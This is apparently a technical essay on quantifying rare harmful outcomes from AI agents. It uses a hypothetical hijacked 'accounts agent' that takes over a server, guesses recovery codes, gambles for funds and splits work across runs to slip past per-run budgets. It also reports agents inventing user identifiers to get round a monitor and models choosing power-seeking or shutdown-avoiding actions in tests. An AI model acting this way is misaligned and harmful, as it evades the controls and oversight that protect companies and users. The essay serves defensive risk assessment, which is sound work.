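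Of the 38 studies that Dantas and colleagues reviewed, only ProbGuard uses a probabilistic model of the agent, and they name just one other example outside that set, AgentGuard. They give the evidence for ProbGuard's early warnings their lowest certainty grade because it comes from a single study in two domains. Runtime monitors generally offer guarantees only for single steps or short sequences of steps. The verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, so the 32-step server takeover would be slightly too long for them.

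Intervening can also change how often an agent reaches an outcome, so the frequency the model learned may no longer be accurate. Dantas and colleagues describe an experiment with customer-service tasks in which a monitor blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. When the legitimate route was closed, the agents made up user identifiers and tried other workarounds. Runs recorded before the monitor was added would contain few of these workarounds.

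Another common mistake is to multiply error rates as if the errors were independent. Suppose two detectors check outgoing email for personal data, and each misses 1% of cases. Both will miss the same case 0.01% of the time if their errors are independent, but up to 1% of the time if they tend to fail on the same emails. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) computes an upper bound on the probability of a policy violation that holds however such errors are correlated. The paper reports a better balance of security and usefulness than earlier methods on benchmarks for agents that use terminals and tools. The bound still depends on accurate measurements of each detector's error rate.

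### Outcomes too rare to appear in tests

Counting how often a bad outcome occurs gives limited information when it never occurs. If the outcome has probability p in each run, the chance of n independent runs without it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 3/n. The bound is about 10% after thirty clean runs and 0.3% after a thousand. To show that a risk is below one in a million, a tester needs about three million clean runs that resemble real use.

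Deployment then multiplies whatever risk is left. Over N independent runs, the probability that the outcome happens at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ,

and the expected number of times is pN. At one in a million per run, a thousand runs carry a 0.1% chance of at least one event. Ten million runs give ten expected events, and the chance of none at all is about one in 22,000. (The formula also covers somebody who retries on purpose, as long as a failure doesn't end the attempts.)

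The accounts agent has a four-in-a-million chance of an accidental takeover in each run, so ten million runs would produce about 40 takeovers. A test of a thousand runs would find none 99.6% of the time. That result would put an upper bound of 0.3% on the probability, which is consistent with up to 30,000 takeovers in ten million runs, so it would be almost no help in judging whether to expect 40 or none.

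The average number of events is easy to confuse with the chance of at least one. Angell and colleagues multiply a million queries a day by a one-in-a-million risk and get an average of one harmful output a day. That average is correct, but if runs are independent, the chance of at least one on a given day is 63%, because some days have several and others have none. The average holds even when runs are not independent, but the timing changes. If one popular web page triggers the failure, the ten events expected over ten days may all happen on the same afternoon.

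*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to learn more from a test that found no unsafe answers. A query that produces a safe answer still has some probability of producing an unsafe one, which the paper calls the query's elicitation probability. Testers can estimate it by sampling many answers or, for an unsafe answer with one particular wording, calculate it from the model's token probabilities. The paper examines how the highest elicitation probability grows as the number of queries increases.

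Jones and colleagues found that when the highest elicitation probability in a set of queries is written as 10⁻ˣ, x tends to shrink by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. In a test of 1,000 queries, for example, the worst might have an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁴ and the tenth-worst 10⁻⁶. The tenth-worst of 1,000 is roughly what one would expect as the worst of 100, so a tenfold increase took x from 6 to 4. Shrinking by the same factor, x would be 2.67 for 10,000 queries and 1.78 for 100,000. The forecast is therefore that the worst of 100,000 queries would draw out the bad answer about 1.7% of the time, although no query in the test did so more than 0.01% of the time. The actual method fits a straight line to the ten worst queries after converting each probability p to −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, predicts that the tail will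 often look straight on this scale.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, mostly using several Claude models from 2024. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten of the truth, compared with 72% across all test sizes. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, against 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. If the 72% and the 1.7 cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. It is better to forecast too high than too low, and the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

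Someone searching for a weakness would want the worst query. For accidents, Jones and colleagues combine the probabilities of all n queries into an aggregate risk, 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), which is the many-runs formula with a different probability for each run. This aggregate risk can be high even when no single query is dangerous. The average error in forecasting it from 1,000 queries was 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.5 for the bell curve.

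The experiment closest to agents used system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose between two actions in a described situation, one of which sought power, avoided a shutdown or moved the model's own data elsewhere. Forecasts of the bad choice's highest probability were off by 0.05 on average. On questions where no prompt in the test had made the bad choice more likely than the other, the average error rose to 0.14, only slightly better than the bell curve's error of 0.18. Choosing between described actions is also very different from carrying out a plan with real tools.

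The largest extrapolation covered three orders of magnitude, so a forecast from a thousand queries to a billion would go well beyond the evidence. The test and the deployment also used the same kind of queries. That would no longer be true with new users, new tasks or an attacker who adapts to the model's answers, which are probably the cases a company most wants to know about.

Later work mostly tries to measure small probabilities with fewer samples. Angell and colleagues make an unsafe version of a model by altering its internal activity, sample from that version, and correct for the change. Suppose the altered model gives a harmful answer in 50 of 500 samples, and the original would give each of those answers a thousandth as often. Each one counts as 0.001, so the estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000. With 500 samples from the original model, a tester would have a 95% chance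 of seeing no harmful answers. In practice, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match plain sampling, but it works only on models whose internals the tester can change.

The same study shows that testing only one answer per request can miss harmful answers. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, responded harmfully to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when the testers took one answer to each, always choosing the most likely token. When they drew 10,000 random answers to each request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

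RareTrap, a method from Eshra and colleagues, estimates the probability of rare events without access to a model's internals. It breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. To study extremely long answers, for example, it might keep the tenth of prompts with the longest answers, generate variations that produce answers at least as long, and again keep the top tenth by length. After four rounds, the remaining prompts represent about one in 10,000 of the original distribution. The method produced estimates for ten open models and for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with as few as 200 evaluations. But the behaviours tested were excessive length and repetition, and the prompts came from random numbers mapped onto another model's vocabulary. Eshra and colleagues therefore present the results as a way to compare models under fixed conditions, not as rates to expect in use.

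These methods for rare behaviour all estimate the probability of a single answer or choice. A server takeover takes dozens of steps, and the agent's early actions change what it sees later, so none of their accuracy figures applies directly to whole runs.

The obvious score for comparing such methods, the error in orders of magnitude, is infinite whenever a method returns exactly zero, as plain counting often does for rare events. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a family of scores that stay finite at zero and let the tester choose how much more to penalise underestimates than overestimates. For an outcome like the server takeover, the tester should penalise underestimates more.

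## The cost of reaching an outcome

The maximal reach probability leaves out the cost of each attempt. In the four-state example, the accounts agent has a 2/3 probability of reaching the outcome only because it can search old email again whenever a search leads back to Start. In practice each search costs money, so the probability of reaching the outcome within a given budget also matters.

Two standard measures account for cost. The least expected cost is the lowest average cost that any available policy incurs before the agent enters the outcome. The budget-limited reach probability, F(b), is the highest probability of entering the outcome at a total cost of at most b. It is F(b, t) without the time limit. The two measures can favour different policies.

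### An average cost and a fixed budget

Suppose an agent needs a server password. It can guess the answer to a reset question for $1 a try, with a 10% chance of success each time, or buy the password from a criminal forum for $8, which always works. Guessing until it succeeds costs $10 on average, so buying has the lower expected cost. But an agent with less than $8 can't buy the password, so it should guess. Guessing works 27.1% of the time with $3 and 52.2% of the time with $7. With $8, the agent should buy, because eight guesses work only 57.0% of the time.

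With better odds, the two measures conflict in the opposite direction. If each guess worked 20% of the time, guessing until one worked would cost $5 on average, less than buying. An agent with exactly $8 should still buy, though, because all eight guesses would fail 17% of the time. With $10, it could guess up to twice and buy if both guesses failed. That policy always succeeds within the budget and costs $6.92 on average.

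F(b) is usually the better measure of danger, because an attacker with $3 can still guess three times, however much it costs on average to succeed by guessing. The least expected cost suits someone with plenty of money who wants to reach the same outcome many times.

The least expected cost is also unhelpful when the risk of permanent failure is unavoidable. *Efficient Algorithms for Time- and Cost-Bounded Probabilistic Model Checking* treats the cost of a run that never reaches its goal as infinite, so any unavoidable chance of such a run makes the average infinite too. The four-state agent fails a third of the time under its best policy, so its least expected cost is infinite, and it would still be infinite if the agent failed only once in a million runs. Averaging over successful runs alone avoids this but makes attempts that are very unlikely to succeed look cheap. By that measure, a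 single guess at the 30-bit recovery code costs $0.00001, even though it will almost certainly fail.

### Computing the highest probability within a budget

The usual way to compute F(b) is to make the money already spent part of the state. "Password found, $3 spent" and "password found, $9 spent" become two different states, and the problem turns into ordinary reachability, which value iteration can solve. Counting down the money left comes to the same thing. Let V(s, r) be the best chance of entering the outcome from state s with r dollars left. It is 1 if s is already in the outcome. Otherwise

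V(s, r) = the maximum, over actions a with price c(a) ≤ r, of Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′, r − c(a)),

and it is 0 if the agent can't afford any action that might help.

In the four-state example, suppose the exploit costs $1, a search of old email costs $2 and a login costs $1. The probabilities are unchanged.

| Money left | Password: log in | Start: run the exploit | Start: search old email | Best value of Start |
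|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | Too expensive | Too expensive | Too expensive | 0 |
| $1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | Too expensive | 0.3 |
| $2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| $3 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.52 | 0.52 |
| $5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.52 = 0.608 | 0.608 |

With $2, the agent could search but would then have no money left to log in, so it should try the exploit instead. With $3, it should search, and if the search leads back to Start, it should spend its last dollar on the exploit. With $5, its probability of reaching the outcome is already 91% of what it would be with unlimited money. The best action depends only on the current state and the money left. *Efficient Algorithms* states the general result that some optimal policy ignores the rest of the history and never chooses actions at random.

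The main difficulty is memory, because the number of states grows in proportion to the budget. If every price is a whole number of cents, a $16 budget needs 1,601 copies of each state. If one action costs $0.00001, the unit must be that small, and the same budget needs 1.6 million copies. *Efficient Algorithms* gives three methods that avoid the copies. One modifies value iteration to work upwards from a budget of zero on a single set of states, reusing the values from the budget just below.

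These methods give the whole curve of F, the probability for every budget up to b, without extra computation. A company can learn much more from this curve than from an average. For example, the curve might show that most of the risk comes from attackers with less than $5.

### Several resources at once

An agent uses up time, tokens and access quotas as well as money. *Maximal Cost-Bounded Reachability Probability on Continuous-Time Markov Decision Processes* (Fu, 2013) treats time as one more cost, which accumulates at a rate of one per unit of time in every state. This makes a deadline the same kind of limit as a budget, but each limit needs its own counter. If a $16 budget is counted in cents and a 24-hour deadline in minutes, every state needs about 2.3 million copies, one for each combination of the two counts. Fu's method can approximate, to any chosen accuracy, the maximum probability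 of reaching the outcome within the limits, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of resources.

When reaching an outcome takes several resources, such as money and time, the least cost can be a set of trade-offs rather than a single number. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of reaching an outcome whether it runs parallel copies of itself for one hour at a total cost of $40 or runs one copy for eight hours at a total cost of $10. Neither option is better in both money and time. The Pareto curve, or frontier, is the set of combinations that the agent can't improve in one respect without losing in another. According to *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2008), this curve generally contains infinitely many points, but a computer can approximate it in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the model and the accuracy required.

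An analyst often doesn't need the whole curve. *Pareto Curves for Probabilistic Model Checking* (2012) also covers narrower questions, such as whether any policy has at least a 60% chance of success at an average cost of at most $5, or what the highest chance of success is within that average cost limit.

Limiting an agent's average cost to $4 is less strict than giving it a fixed budget of $4. In the password example with 10% guesses, the agent could toss a coin, buy the password for $8 on heads and do nothing on tails. It would succeed half the time at an average cost of $4. With a fixed budget of $4, the best it can do is guess four times, which works 34.4% of the time. If a company caps only its agents' average spending per run, some runs can cost much more than the cap.

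An exchange rate between the resources would reduce the frontier to one number, but people differ in the rate they would use. The fast route above costs $30 more and saves seven hours, so it suits anyone who values an hour at more than about $4.29. An attacker who expects the company to notice within two hours would pay far more than that per hour.

### Security against an attacker with limited computation

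Cryptographers faced the same problem with "impossible" long before AI agents existed. In the 1940s Claude Shannon proved that perfect secrecy, where even unlimited computation reveals nothing about a message, needs a secret key at least as long as everything the sender encrypts with it. Keys that long are impractical for most uses. With a shorter key, an attacker can in principle try every possible key and see which produces a readable message, so the plain reachable set includes breaking almost every practical scheme.

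Cryptographers replaced the requirement that a scheme be "impossible to break" with (t, ε)-security, which requires that no attacker using at most t computation succeed with probability above ε. This is an upper limit on reach probability, F(t) ≤ ε, where the budget t is computation and Π contains every conceivable attack method.

If a scheme has a 128-bit key, an attacker who checks a billion keys a second on each of a million computers gets through about 2⁸⁰ keys in 38 years. The chance of finding the right key in that time is 2⁻⁴⁸, or about one in 280 trillion. The scheme could not meet a definition that required ε to be zero, because the attacker might guess the key, or one that set no limit on t, because the attacker could eventually try every key.

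Some goals need a correction for luck. If the attacker only has to tell whether an encrypted message is "yes" or "no", tossing a coin gives the right answer half the time, so the definition limits how far the attacker's success rate can rise above one half.

Much of this carries over to agents. The definition covers every method within the budget, so nobody has to predict which one an attacker will choose. It also gives a precise meaning to Miller and Shapiro's word "feasibly". The accounts agent can make a million guesses at the 30-bit recovery code for $10, with less than a 0.1% chance of finding it, so the code is (1,000,000 guesses, 0.001)-secure against guessing. A company can then decide whether 0.1% is low enough.

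The evidence behind the two numbers carries over much less well. Cryptographers usually prove security by reduction. They show how to convert any attack on the scheme into a method for solving some mathematical problem with a similar amount of computation, and then assume that the problem is hard. The assumption may be false, but it is precise and many people have tested it. The security of a company's email server, or of the clerk who approves its payments, doesn't rest on any such problem. If testers with $500 get in 2% of the time, that rate is only a lower bound on the success rate an attacker could achieve with $500.

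Defenders in cryptography also have an unusual advantage, because adding one bit to a key doubles the work of trying every key but adds almost no work for the user. Few office security measures hinder an attacker so much for so little effort, so a realistic ε for an agent is probably nearer 1% than 2⁻⁴⁸. Any such figure also needs a date, because the price of a successful run keeps falling.

A (t, ε) guarantee also applies only to attackers with the access its definition allows. If somebody once emailed the 128-bit key to a colleague, the accounts agent can find the key with a $2 search.

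### Power and what it costs to use

Political scientists had a similar argument about power between people. Dahl, in *The Concept of Power* (1957), started from the idea that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do. Dahl measured the amount of power as a difference between two probabilities,

M = p₁ − p₂,

where p₁ is the probability that B acts in a certain way if A does some particular thing, and p₂ is the probability that B acts in that way if A doesn't. In Dahl's example, a student called Jones has a 1% chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. A polite request leaves the chance at 1%, so it gives the professor no power over Jones's reading. A threat to fail Jones raises it to 99%, so M is 0.98. M can also be negative, as when a father's request to mow the lawn makes his son go swimming instead.

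Reach probability does not include such a subtraction. Dahl imagines a man on a street corner who commands all the drivers to keep to the right. They do, but he has no power over them because they would have done so anyway. Similarly, the accounts agent has a reach probability close to 1 for "the staff get paid on Friday", even if a separate payroll system pays them whatever the agent does. Subtracting the probability of the outcome when the agent does nothing corrects this, much as cryptographers correct for coin tossing.

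Dahl's measure leaves out what A has to give up. Harsanyi (1962), in *Measurement of social power, opportunity costs, and the theory of two‐person bargaining*, argued that an adequate measure must also include both sides' opportunity costs, meaning the value of whatever they forgo. What A forgoes to acquire or use the power is the cost of A's power. What B would lose by refusing is the strength of A's power, because it measures B's incentive to comply. (For cases where each side can put pressure on the other, Harsanyi developed a separate measure of strength from game theory.)

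The case for including A's costs depends on what the concept of power is for. Baldwin reports in *The Power of Positive Sanctions* (1971) that Harsanyi thought social scientists use the concept largely to describe the policy options open to A, and a list of options without their costs describes them badly. Suppose a payment of $10,000 would also make Jones 99% likely to read the book. Dahl's formula gives the threat and the payment the same M, 0.98, but a professor with $100 to spare can use only the threat.

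B's costs help explain why p₁ is high. Jones gives in because failing the course would be worse for him than reading the book. If he were about to leave the university anyway, the threat would probably have no effect.

An example in Baldwin's *Power and Social Exchange* (1978) closely resembles choosing a policy under a budget. A customer who wants a loaf of bread can threaten the shopkeeper with a gun, beg on his knees, offer a million dollars or pay the marked price. Each method has some chance of success and some cost, and paying the marked price is probably the best balance. Baldwin also compares asking whether B is "willing" to do something with asking whether General Motors is "willing" to provide a car, because nobody can answer either question without a price. The chance that a clerk approves a false invoice may likewise depend on what the sender offers or threatens, which would make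 it a curve, like F(b).

Riker (1964), in *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power*, compared five formal definitions of power and left Harsanyi's addition, opportunity costs, to a footnote because he thought they did not affect the basic theory. This is defensible for Dahl's formula, which always refers to a particular act, since specifying the act precisely enough also settles its cost. But a reach probability is the maximum over all the policies the agent could follow, and the budget determines which policies are included, so leaving out cost can change the probability itself.

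Later accounts tend to list cost separately. The encyclopedia entry *Interpersonal Power* treats the amount of power, its strength and its costs as distinct items. Baldwin, in *Power and International Relations*, separates the probability that one actor can affect another from the costs to each, and points out that political power has no common unit for adding these up, whereas purchasing power can be measured in money. This is less of a problem for AI agents, because tokens and computing time have market prices, but it still applies to costs such as losing access once somebody notices the attack.

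Harsanyi counts both the cost of acquiring power and the cost of using it, and for software the two can be very different. If finding a flaw costs $1,000 and each use costs $2, the first break-in costs $1,002, but the average over 500 targets is $4. An assessment of one company alone would therefore greatly overstate the cost per target to an attacker who plans to use the flaw everywhere.

### Whose budget counts

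In Harsanyi's measure, the relevant costs are those of whoever exercises the power. With an AI agent, it is less clear who that is.

The budget for an accident is the most that one run of the agent may spend, so a $10 limit rules out an accidental 32-step server takeover, which costs $16. If the agent's own user misuses it deliberately, the budget is whatever the user is willing to pay across as many runs as needed.

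An attacker who hijacks the agent by email spends less than either, because the company pays the $16 for tokens and the attacker pays only to send the email. The limit of $10 per run may not help much. In the first run, the agent could complete 20 steps at $0.50 each and save its notes to a file. A second email would start another run with another $10, in which the agent could read the notes and complete the remaining 12 steps. To prevent this, the company has to limit total spending across all runs that can build on one another's work.

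The spending that the company's controls would allow, whoever pays for it, determines what can happen and belongs in F(b). The attacker's own expenses are a separate sum, which affects whether anyone would bother to try. Adding the two would make the takeover look like a $16 attack, although it costs the attacker almost nothing.

A fixed budget can also fail if the agent gains money along the way. *Efficient Algorithms* and Fu both define costs as non-negative, so the remaining money can never rise. But an agent with a payment tool might be able to trade, sell something or move funds into an account it controls.

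Suppose the accounts agent has $10, needs $16 for one attempt at the takeover, and can place $1 bets that either double the stake or lose it. If it has a 60% chance of winning each bet, it reaches $16 before running out of money 98.4% of the time. This falls to 62.5% with fair bets and 8.6% with a 40% chance of winning each bet. In the 40% case, the agent can do much better by betting more at once. It can bet $6 and, if it loses, bet its remaining $4 and then, if that wins, the resulting $8. This gets it to $16 with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 49.6%. These are the chances of affording one attempt, which then succeeds about 0.08% of the time.

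If an agent can make favourable bets, its starting budget barely limits which outcomes it can afford. An agent that starts with $10, wins 60% of its $1 bets and has no time limit has a 98.3% chance of never running out of money. In that case its balance grows without bound, so it can eventually pay for any outcome that has a finite price.

If an agent can earn money, an analyst needs a time limit even to compute which outcomes the agent can reach on a given budget. The state must include the agent's balance, and because the balance has no upper limit, the number of states is infinite. Limiting the number of steps makes it finite again. If the agent can gain at most $20 a step, then after H steps it has at most its starting balance plus 20H dollars.

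A company can keep a fixed budget meaningful by counting every payment and ignoring income. An agent with a $10 limit on total payments then has to stop at $10, however much it has earned. This works only for money that passes through accounts the company controls. If the agent finds the login for somebody else's cloud account and runs its programs there, the company's records show no payment for the computing. Only the cost of finding the login then limits the agent, and that might again be one $2 search of old email.

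## How repeated attempts turn a low probability into a cost

One attempt at the server takeover has about one chance in 1,260 of succeeding. How well that protects the company depends on whether the accounts agent can try again after a failure. If it can, the low probability only determines the average cost of a takeover, which some attackers will be willing to pay.

### From a probability to a price

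Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, whatever happened in earlier attempts. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds then follows the formula for accidents over many runs:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With p = 0.001, a hundred attempts succeed 9.5% of the time, a thousand 63% and three thousand 95%.

Now let each attempt cost c, and let E be the average total cost of trying until one attempt succeeds. The agent pays c for the first attempt and, with probability 1 − p, is back where it started. So E = c + (1 − p)E, which gives

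E = c/p.

In *Cost-of-Pass*, Erol, El and colleagues (2025) call this quantity "cost-of-pass" and use it to compare language models. It is infinite when p is zero. At $1 an attempt and p = 0.001, the average cost of a success is $1,000, but 37% of attackers would still not have succeeded after spending that much, and 5% would not have succeeded after spending $3,000.

A weak, cheap model can be the better buy, because the cost of an attempt matters as much as its chance of success. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues tested this in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues. Five attempts with DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct cost 3.6 cents per issue and solved 29.6% of the issues. One attempt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model at the time, cost 17 cents per issue and solved 26.7%. Tokens may make up less than half of c. In a July 2026 review of capability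 metrics, METR recommends counting every cost of a run, including any experiments the agent has to pay for. For an attacker, c might include a new email account for each attempt.

Retries work like this only if the attempts are independent, the agent recognises success, and a failure leaves the agent able to try again. Attempts also have to be cheap. The formulas still hold for expensive attempts, but nobody will carry out the retries they describe.

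Guessing the 30-bit recovery code, outcome C, comes close to meeting all four conditions. A guess costs almost nothing, the service reports whether it was right, and a wrong guess changes nothing. If the agent guesses at random each time, it needs 2³⁰ guesses on average, the same as the number of possible codes. If it never repeats a guess, the guesses are no longer independent, but it needs only half as many on average and never more than 2³⁰. If the service locks the agent out after ten guesses, failure becomes terminal, and the chance of success drops to one in 107 million however much the agent spends.

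Dependence between attempts can also hurt the attacker. If an exploit fails because the company has fixed the flaw, it will probably fail the next thousand times too.

### Starting again or retrying one step

An attempt at outcome B, the takeover, ends at the first failed step. Write q for the chance that a step succeeds and n for the number of steps. An attempt then lasts (1 − qⁿ)/(1 − q) steps on average, and the agent needs 1/qⁿ attempts on average. Multiplying the two gives

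(1/qⁿ − 1)/(1 − q) steps in total.

For B, with q = 0.8 and n = 32, an attempt lasts about five steps and the total is about 6,300 steps. (Multiplying 1,262 attempts by the full $16 would overstate the cost more than sixfold, because nearly all attempts fail early.)

But a failed step may leave the earlier ones intact, so the agent only has to repeat the step that failed. In that case, each step takes 1/q tries on average, and the whole takeover takes n/q, or 40 tries.

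| Outcome | Average cost if each failure sends the agent back to the start | Average cost if the agent can retry the failed step |
|---|---|---|
| B. Takes over an internal server | About 6,300 steps, $3,150, 8.8 days | 40 steps, $20, 80 minutes |
| C. Guesses a 30-bit recovery code | About 1.07 billion guesses, $10,700, 12.4 days | The same, since there is only one step |
| D. Gets a billion heads | More than 2 to the power of a billion flips | 2 billion flips, $20,000, 23 days |

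Outcome D was chosen to be absurdly unlikely, and it still is if the agent must flip all the heads in one unbroken run. If the agent can flip again after each tails, a patient attacker with $20,000 could achieve it.

The effect on the budget-limited reach probability is just as large. A budget of $20 pays for 40 steps of B. Within those steps, the agent reaches a complete takeover 0.2% of the time if every failure sends it back to the start, and 59% of the time if it can retry in place. Raising the budget to $25 brings the probability with retries in place above 99%.

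Real break-ins probably lie between the two cases, often nearer to retrying in place, because an agent that finds a password still has it after the next step fails. A company can push the agent back towards the start by changing passwords and rebuilding the affected machine after a failed attempt, but blocking only the failed step leaves the agent's earlier progress intact.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, showed how far error correction at each step can take a fallible model. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between three pegs, with 20 disks and 1,048,575 moves. A model that gets one move in a thousand wrong has practically no chance of an unbroken run of that length. Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate call of a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, and kept asking until one answer led every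 other by three votes. If each call is right with probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, the right answer reaches a lead of k votes first with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

With p = 0.999 and k = 3, a move goes wrong about once in a billion times, so the system should get all million moves right 99.9% of the time. It solved the puzzle without an error. The required lead k grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so the expected cost of s moves grows roughly as s ln s. If each call has to produce several moves, the cost grows exponentially with the number of moves per call, because separate calls rarely agree on a whole sequence.

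The puzzle suited this method because the prompt contained a correct strategy and the votes took place before each move, so a wrong answer never moved a disk. Voting also requires that separate calls make different mistakes. Meyerson and colleagues found more moves with two wrong votes than they would expect if errors were independent, and reduced the number by discarding answers that were too long or badly formatted. Even so, one move needed 18 rounds of voting. An agent attempting a break-in, by contrast, has no guaranteed strategy, and a wrong command may set off an alarm.

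### When a failure can end everything

Let d be the probability that a failed attempt is terminal, for example because somebody notices it and locks the agent out. The agent's chance X of eventual success satisfies

X = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)X,

since it either succeeds now or fails unnoticed and faces the same situation again. Solving for X gives

X = p / (p + (1 − p)d).

If no failures are caught (d = 0), the eventual chance of success, X, is 1. If every failure is caught (d = 1), the agent gets a single attempt and X is p. With d = 0.1, an outcome with p = 0.001 has an eventual chance of only about 1%, because the agent gets about ten attempts before somebody stops it, while an outcome with p = 0.5 reaches 91%. Detection therefore lowers the chance of success most for outcomes that need many tries. Holding that chance to about a half requires d to be roughly as large as p. Catching one failure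 in a thousand therefore roughly halves the eventual chance of an attack that works once in a thousand times, but barely changes it for an attack that works half the time.

Unlimited money does not raise this ceiling. It only removes the other reason to stop.

In the server takeover, retrying in place still works much better than restarting when failures can be detected. If each failure carries a 10% risk of lockout, an agent that has to restart gets in 0.8% of the time. An agent that can repeat the failed step completes each step with probability 0.8/(0.8 + 0.02), or 97.6%, and all 32 steps with probability 45%. Small risks add up over the many failures on a long route, so D's chance of success falls sharply again under much lighter monitoring. Even if only one tails in a billion leads to a lockout, the chance of finishing is 37%, and at one in a million it is practically zero.

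The formula assumes that d stays the same for every attempt, but a lockout after exactly ten failures has no effect on the first nine. This makes no difference against the recovery code, because a 10% risk per guess also allows ten guesses on average and gives the same one in 107 million chance of success. An attack with p = 0.5, however, succeeds 99.9% of the time with ten guaranteed attempts, compared with 91% under a constant 10% risk. A fixed limit on the number of failures is therefore weak protection against attacks that are likely to work early.

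A lockout may also be terminal only for one account. Suppose the attacker can get a fresh start for a price L. The average cost of success becomes

(c + (1 − p)dL)/p.

At c = $1, p = 0.001, d = 0.1 and L = $20, the expected cost of a success is about $3,000 instead of $1,000. The lockout triples the cost but doesn't make the attack impossible. An attacker who would accept any account can also spread the guesses across many accounts. Ten guesses at each of a million accounts have a 0.9% chance of hitting at least one 30-bit code.

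Some attempts carry no risk of detection because they never touch the target. If the accounts agent can install the server's software on a machine of its own, it can fail there thousands of times and try only a working exploit on the company's server. The relevant p is then the chance that an exploit that worked on the copy also works on the company's server, which may be high.

### Recognising success

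An attacker guessing a recovery code knows at once when a guess is right. Many other tasks give no such signal, and the agent may stop at a wrong result that looks right. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives what happens when a checker accepts a correct answer with probability τ and a wrong one with probability f. As the number of attempts grows, the chance of ending up with a correct answer approaches

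τp / (τp + (1 − p)f).

If the checker never rejects a correct answer (τ = 1), this is the detection formula with f in place of d, because accepting a wrong answer ends the search just as a lockout does. With p = 0.001 and a checker that passes one wrong answer in ten, the accepted answer is correct about 1% of the time, however many attempts the agent makes.

In experiments by Brown and colleagues, going from 100 to 10,000 attempts per problem raised the share of mathematics problems with at least one correct answer from 82.9% to 98.4%. When a majority vote or a learned scoring model chose the answer, the extra attempts helped far less, raising the share answered correctly from 40.5% to 41.4% at best. Adding more judges doesn't solve the problem of choosing the correct answer, since judges tend to accept the same wrong ones. Iyengar finds that a third of the wrong answers on one set of mathematics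 problems were accepted by at least six of eight language models acting as judges.

More attempts can even make matters worse if a wrong answer does damage. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) models code that passes its tests but contains subtle bugs, and finds that extra attempts soon do more harm than good. The agent solves the easy tasks in the first few attempts. On the hard ones that remain, whatever eventually passes the tests is more likely to be wrong.

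McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured how much reliable feedback helps agents that can submit repeatedly. They ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five sets of tasks, with up to 999 submissions per run. After each submission, the agent learned either whether its answer was correct or only that the system had saved it, depending on the condition. On Humanity's Last Exam, which has expert-level questions from many fields, repeated submission added 25.2 percentage points with feedback on correctness and 9.3 without. On the programming tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, it added 16.0 points with that feedback and 12.7 without. The other three sets showed no significant benefit from feedback.

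These figures probably understate the value of feedback in practice. McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as solved if any of its submissions was correct, so an agent without feedback lost nothing by moving from a right answer to a wrong one. Its main handicap was that it stopped trying new answers, which made permission to retry 999 times of little use. The system ended a run once the agent had submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row, and without feedback 98% of the runs on Humanity's Last Exam ended that way.

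f varies a good deal between attacks. A stolen password either opens the account or doesn't, so f is close to zero. An agent that tries to divert salary payments may not know for weeks whether it has succeeded. A company can raise f by planting a decoy customer list that an intruder will mistake for the real one.

### When some tasks are much harder than others

The retry formula describes one task with one value of p. Published success rates are usually averages over many tasks, and putting an average into the formula overestimates the chance that repeated attempts will succeed. In *Large Language Monkeys*, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the SWE-bench Lite issues with one attempt each. If every issue had had a 15.9% chance, 27 attempts at each would have solved 99% of them, but the model solved 56% with 250 attempts at each.

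Iyengar gives a similar case and explains it. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, solves a mathematics problem 27% of the time on average, so the formula predicts a 96% chance of success within ten tries. The measured rates for the individual problems give 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128. Switching to a different model helps less than one might hope, since Gemma-7B gets stuck on mostly the same problems.

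Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, looked at each problem separately and found that the formula holds there: the chance of continued failure shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. The average over problems improves far more slowly, often as a power law, because a few problems have a tiny p. A simple case shows how this happens. If the values of p are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average failure rate after k attempts is

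∫₀¹ (1 − p)ᵏ dp = 1/(k + 1).

After ten attempts, 9.1% of such tasks remain unsolved. If every task had p = 0.5, the figure would be 0.1%.

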